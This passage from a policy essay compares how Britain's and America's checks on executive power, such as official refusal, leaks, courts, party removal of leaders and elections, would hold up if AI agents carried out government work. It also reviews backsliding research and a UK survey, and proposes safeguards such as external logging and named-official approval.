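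American officials may provide more restraint than British ones, partly because US law protects those who refuse unlawful orders. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) adds that much of the work of federal agencies remains outside the president's control because it is so large and complex. AI could change this. The scholars writing in Lawfare expect it to serve as a "cognitive proxy" that applies the president's preferences at every level of government. On this evidence, the United States could have more administrative restraint to lose than Britain. The difference is hard to measure because the public seldom hears when officials talk a minister out of an order.

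### What a secure majority could change

The case for greater exposure is stronger when a government wants to change the rules. A British government with a majority could use ordinary legislation to repeal the 2010 Act on the civil service, let AI make decisions that now need an official, and restrict appeals. The Commons passed the Rwanda bill within six weeks, and New Zealand's parliament passed its pay equity law in two days. Ministers might not need a new Act. Prospect points out that they could use existing Henry VIII clauses to do by regulation what Donald Trump has tried to do by executive order, and on a far greater scale. Courts could still quash regulations that went beyond the parent Act, as they did with the protest regulations.

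A majority also controls how closely Parliament examines such changes. In *Parliamentary Rules in Democratic Backsliding and Resilient Design*, Rogers calls manipulating parliamentary procedure one of the most effective and least visible ways to erode democracy.

AI is likely to help ministers more than it helps MPs. In *Parliaments must modernise to avoid AI-induced executive dominance*, published by the University of Birmingham, Franklin De Vrieze of the Westminster Foundation for Democracy warns that governments are adopting AI faster than the legislatures that oversee them. Lawfare suggests this is because the executive has more tasks to give to AI and can act as one body, while a legislature's members disagree about what they want. British officials already have an AI tool, Parlex, that helps them predict which MPs will object to a bill.

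*Preventing the UK from going the way of the US* (2026), by the campaign group The 99% Organisation, estimates a 30–35% chance that, without preventive action, a British government will carry out something like Project 2025, the plan that American conservatives wrote for Trump's second term. The group estimated the probability of each step in a scenario and combined them, so the result is only as reliable as those guesses. It also observes that American leaders relied on their constitution for protection, which "now looks naïve". That is a reason for Britain to want more formal vetoes, but also to doubt how much they protect a country.

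### How parties remove prime ministers

A governing party can replace a prime minister without an election, whereas removing a US president before the end of a term takes a majority of the House of Representatives and two-thirds of the Senate. When Keir Starmer announced that he would resign, Britain was set to get its seventh leader in ten years, according to Reuters' *Explainer-UK PM Starmer says he will resign, how is his successor chosen?* (2026). The table shows how long the last three forced departures took.

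| Prime minister | Start of the final crisis | Days until resignation announced | Further days in office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boris Johnson | First cabinet resignations, 5 July 2022 | 2 | 61 |
| Liz Truss | Tax-cutting "mini-Budget", 23 September 2022 | 27 | 5 |
| Keir Starmer | Heavy losses in local and devolved elections, 7 May 2026 | 46 | 28 |

Truss announced her resignation after 45 days in office, following what Mathers calls a backbench rebellion (*Liz Truss*, 2022). Starmer's removal took longer because his critics had no candidate ready. By 11 May, about 80 Labour MPs had called for him to set a departure date, and the health secretary resigned three days later. But Andy Burnham, the leading challenger, was not an MP, and Labour's National Executive Committee had blocked him from standing at an earlier by-election. Another Labour MP gave up the seat of Makerfield for him. Burnham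 won it on 18 June, and four days later Starmer announced that he would resign. He acknowledged that he had lost his MPs' support, according to the Irish Examiner's *Andy Burnham sworn in as Labour MP as Starmer resigns* (2026).

Institute for Government's *How do Labour Party leadership contests work?* explains that a challenger needs nominations from 20% of Labour MPs, which meant 81 in 2026. Burnham got 379, leaving too few for anyone else to qualify, so party members never voted. Labour has no binding vote of no confidence in its leader, and Jeremy Corbyn refused to resign after losing a non-binding one in 2016 as leader of the opposition. A prime minister who did the same would risk losing a confidence vote in the Commons. A party can also make its leader harder to remove without Parliament's approval, as Labour did in 2021 when it raised the nomination threshold from 10% to 20%.

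Removal by the party is a real check and much faster than impeachment. But these three leaders lost office because of scandal, economic trouble or unpopularity, not changes to the constitution. MPs are most likely to remove a leader when they fear they may otherwise lose their seats, so this check gives little protection against a popular leader who mistreats an unpopular group, or one whose abuses stay secret. The new leader also inherits the same majority and the same AI systems.

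Even a leader who has lost their party's support can keep control for weeks. As ministers were deserting Starmer, the Institute for Government pointed out that he could still set the timetable for his departure. Caretaker prime ministers are supposed to avoid major new decisions, but only by convention. Johnson stayed in office for 61 days after announcing his resignation, which would be a long time if the government's AI could carry out an order in hours.

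### An order to search benefit records

Suppose a prime minister or president wants to search benefit records for embarrassing facts about political opponents, such as a mental illness or a period of debt, and pass them to friendly journalists.

In Britain, a minister who wanted to use benefit records against opponents would have to involve several people at the Department for Work and Pensions, including analysts who can search the records and probably lawyers. Disclosing a claimant's records without authority is a crime, so the Civil Service Code would require officials to refuse. Any of them might also tell a journalist or an MP. The minister would be more likely to succeed with an order of doubtful legality, such as extra fraud checks on a group that happens to include many opponents, because officials would have to help.

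American officials could refuse the same order. States run food assistance and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, so governors from the other party may hold some of the records. But the president can pardon anyone who breaks federal law while carrying out the order.

If AI agents ran the benefits system and one loyal adviser could instruct them, nobody else would need to know about the search. The agents would refuse only if their developer or the law had made them, and the leader's own staff might control the logs.

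| Check | UK, human staff | UK, AI agents | US, human staff | US, AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Required if clearly unlawful | Only if built in | Legally protected if unlawful | Only if built in |
| Leaks | Many people could leak | Few people know | Many people could leak | Few people know |
| Records held by other governments | Few | Few | Many, held by states | Many, unless states share them |
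| Courts | Can stop it unless Parliament changes the law | Same, if someone finds out | Can stop it and strike down a law allowing it | Same, if someone finds out |
| Removal of the leader | By the governing party | Same, if its MPs find out | By Congress; very hard | Same, if Congress finds out |
| Election | Yes | Yes, if voters find out | Yes | Yes, if voters find out |

AI weakens the same two checks in Britain and America, refusal and leaks, but the countries differ in how much protection is left. Britain is clearly more exposed if the government acts openly, because a majority in Parliament could pass an Act that permits the search, while an American court could strike down a similar law. The difference is much smaller if the government acts in secret, since judges cannot stop a search they do not know about. America's main remaining advantage would then be that states hold their own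 records, and it would lose that advantage if they put their data into a shared federal system.

### Evidence from countries where democracy weakened

No published study appears to have tested whether government AI does more harm in countries with few veto points. Peterson's work is a mathematical model, and Lijphart studied only long-established democracies. Research on democratic backsliding, the weakening of democratic institutions by those in office, can test only the more general belief that veto points protect a country.

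Kukec, Simon and Stenberg (2025), in *Rule of law backsliding across regime types*, compared six countries whose governments tried to weaken the rule of law. They argue that vetoes do not work when everyone who holds one belongs to the same united party. Hungary and Britain both have parliamentary government and no federal system. In Hungary after 2010, the Fidesz party was very united and had enough seats to change the constitution, partly because the electoral system gave the largest party a bonus. The president could veto bills but depended on parliament for re-election. In Britain from 2019 to 2022, the governing party was less united and Boris Johnson met more resistance. The United States has far more vetoes, but they count it with Hungary as a case of successful backsliding, which they attribute to Republican unity across the branches and levels of government.

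This weakens the assumption that many vetoes make a country safe. But Kukec and colleagues deliberately picked countries that fitted their argument and paired each success with a failure in a similar system, so their study cannot show which type of system is more exposed. It does suggest that a British government would be most dangerous if it had both a large majority and a united party.

The recent American record also weakens the case that veto points protect democracy. For the first time in over 50 years, V-Dem's annual *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) does not class the United States as a liberal democracy. Its measure of legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in 2025, although the quality of elections stayed stable. But Britain, which has few veto points, is also among the ten countries the report newly identifies as becoming less democratic.

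Vetoes may create pressure to remove them. *Can political gridlock undermine checks and balances?* (2023) presents a model in which voters must choose between controlling the executive and getting reforms passed. When the legislature blocks a reform they want, they may accept weaker controls and more corruption to get it passed. A laboratory experiment supported the model, but evidence from real countries is limited.

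An essay in New Eastern Europe (2026) on whether parliamentary systems make bad government easier to undo argues that they have proved more resilient than presidential ones. This is a fair point in Britain's favour, but Germany also has a parliamentary system and far more veto points. The advantage may come from being able to remove the leader, which is possible even in a country with many veto points.

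### What British voters think of AI in government

With few vetoes, voters are the main remaining check on a united majority. Responsibility is at least clear, because a government that controls Parliament can hardly blame anyone else. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) tested how people in the UK react when they learn that AI is doing officials' work.

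The researchers analysed answers from 1,198 people selected to resemble the population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each person read three short descriptions of how the government handles tax, welfare claims and decisions about bail. The researchers randomly varied whether human officials or AI did the work, and whether the text mentioned a risk as well as the benefits of AI. After each description, people said how far they agreed that the country was losing control over important government decisions and that "anonymous forces" were making decisions about their lives.

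| Description | Average sense of lost control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Human officials do the work | 4.14 |
| AI does it, with benefits | About 4.50 |
| AI, with benefits, but the state comes to depend on it | 5.43 |
| AI, with benefits, but people may be unable to challenge its decisions | 5.36 |
| AI, with benefits, but people cannot see how it decides | 5.43 |

When the description mentioned only AI's benefits, people trusted the government more than when human officials did the work, but felt less in control. When it added any of the three risks, trust fell below the level for human officials, and roughly two-thirds of people wanted the state to use less AI. When the added risk was dependence, 81.6% of people scored above the middle of the scale for lost control, compared with 45.4% when officials did the work.

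Voters would therefore probably care about these risks if they heard about them. But in the experiment the researchers explained the risks, whereas a government has good reason to advertise only the benefits. Participants also answered within minutes of reading about hypothetical systems, so their answers do not show that they would change their vote years later. None of the descriptions involved ministers deliberately using AI against opponents. Wuttke and colleagues surveyed only people in the UK, so their results cannot show whether Americans would react differently.

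### Remedies that suit a country with few vetoes

In a democracy with few veto points, a majority can add safeguards as quickly as it can remove them. Britain could pass a law on government AI in weeks, while a similar bill in the United States would have to get past many more vetoes. A later majority could repeal the British law just as quickly. Rebuilding a department's experienced staff would take longer, so a decision to replace officials would be much harder to reverse.

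Giving Parliament its own AI would help with the gap in capacity. According to the University of Birmingham, some parliaments already use AI to transcribe debates, help draft amendments and analyse public submissions. These tools would save MPs time but would not show them what a department's AI is doing. Lawfare raises more ambitious possibilities for Congress, such as government AI that automatically reports abuses to chosen committees, or a separate system that audits it without exposing sensitive information. In Britain, such reports should not go only to committees that the government's MPs control. The National Audit Office, which works for Parliament, and the Public Accounts Committee, which an opposition MP chairs, would be better recipients. Even then, information will not stop a government if its MPs do not want to rebel.

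Legal limits on automated decisions would cover some of what Parliament misses. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed Britain's restrictions on decisions that computers make alone, but kept people's right to challenge such a decision and have a human review it. The Act lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement, so the government can adjust a limit on its own conduct. Parliament could put that definition in an Act instead. This would help someone who received a wrong benefit decision, but not someone whose records a minister had searched in secret.

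For the most dangerous powers, such as searching one person's benefit records for any reason other than their claim, the law could require a named official to approve each use and a body outside the department to keep the log. This would restore the chance that someone refuses, and it would add little work because such searches should be rare. It would also make other duties on officials more useful. According to ABC News' *Andy Burnham is poised to become Britain's next prime minister* (2026), Burnham campaigned for a law that makes officials tell the truth about public tragedies, but they can only be candid about what they know. The Institute for Government's proposed civil service act could include the approval and logging requirements.

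Prospect recommends wider reforms, such as putting the prerogative on a statutory basis and cutting back Henry VIII clauses. A hostile government could undo them, but doing so would take time and happen in public. The essay predicts that ministers will do nothing because the present arrangements suit them. But they may soon be in opposition, which gives them a selfish reason to act. The next general election is due by August 2029, and the winner would decide the fate of any limits Labour had not passed by then.
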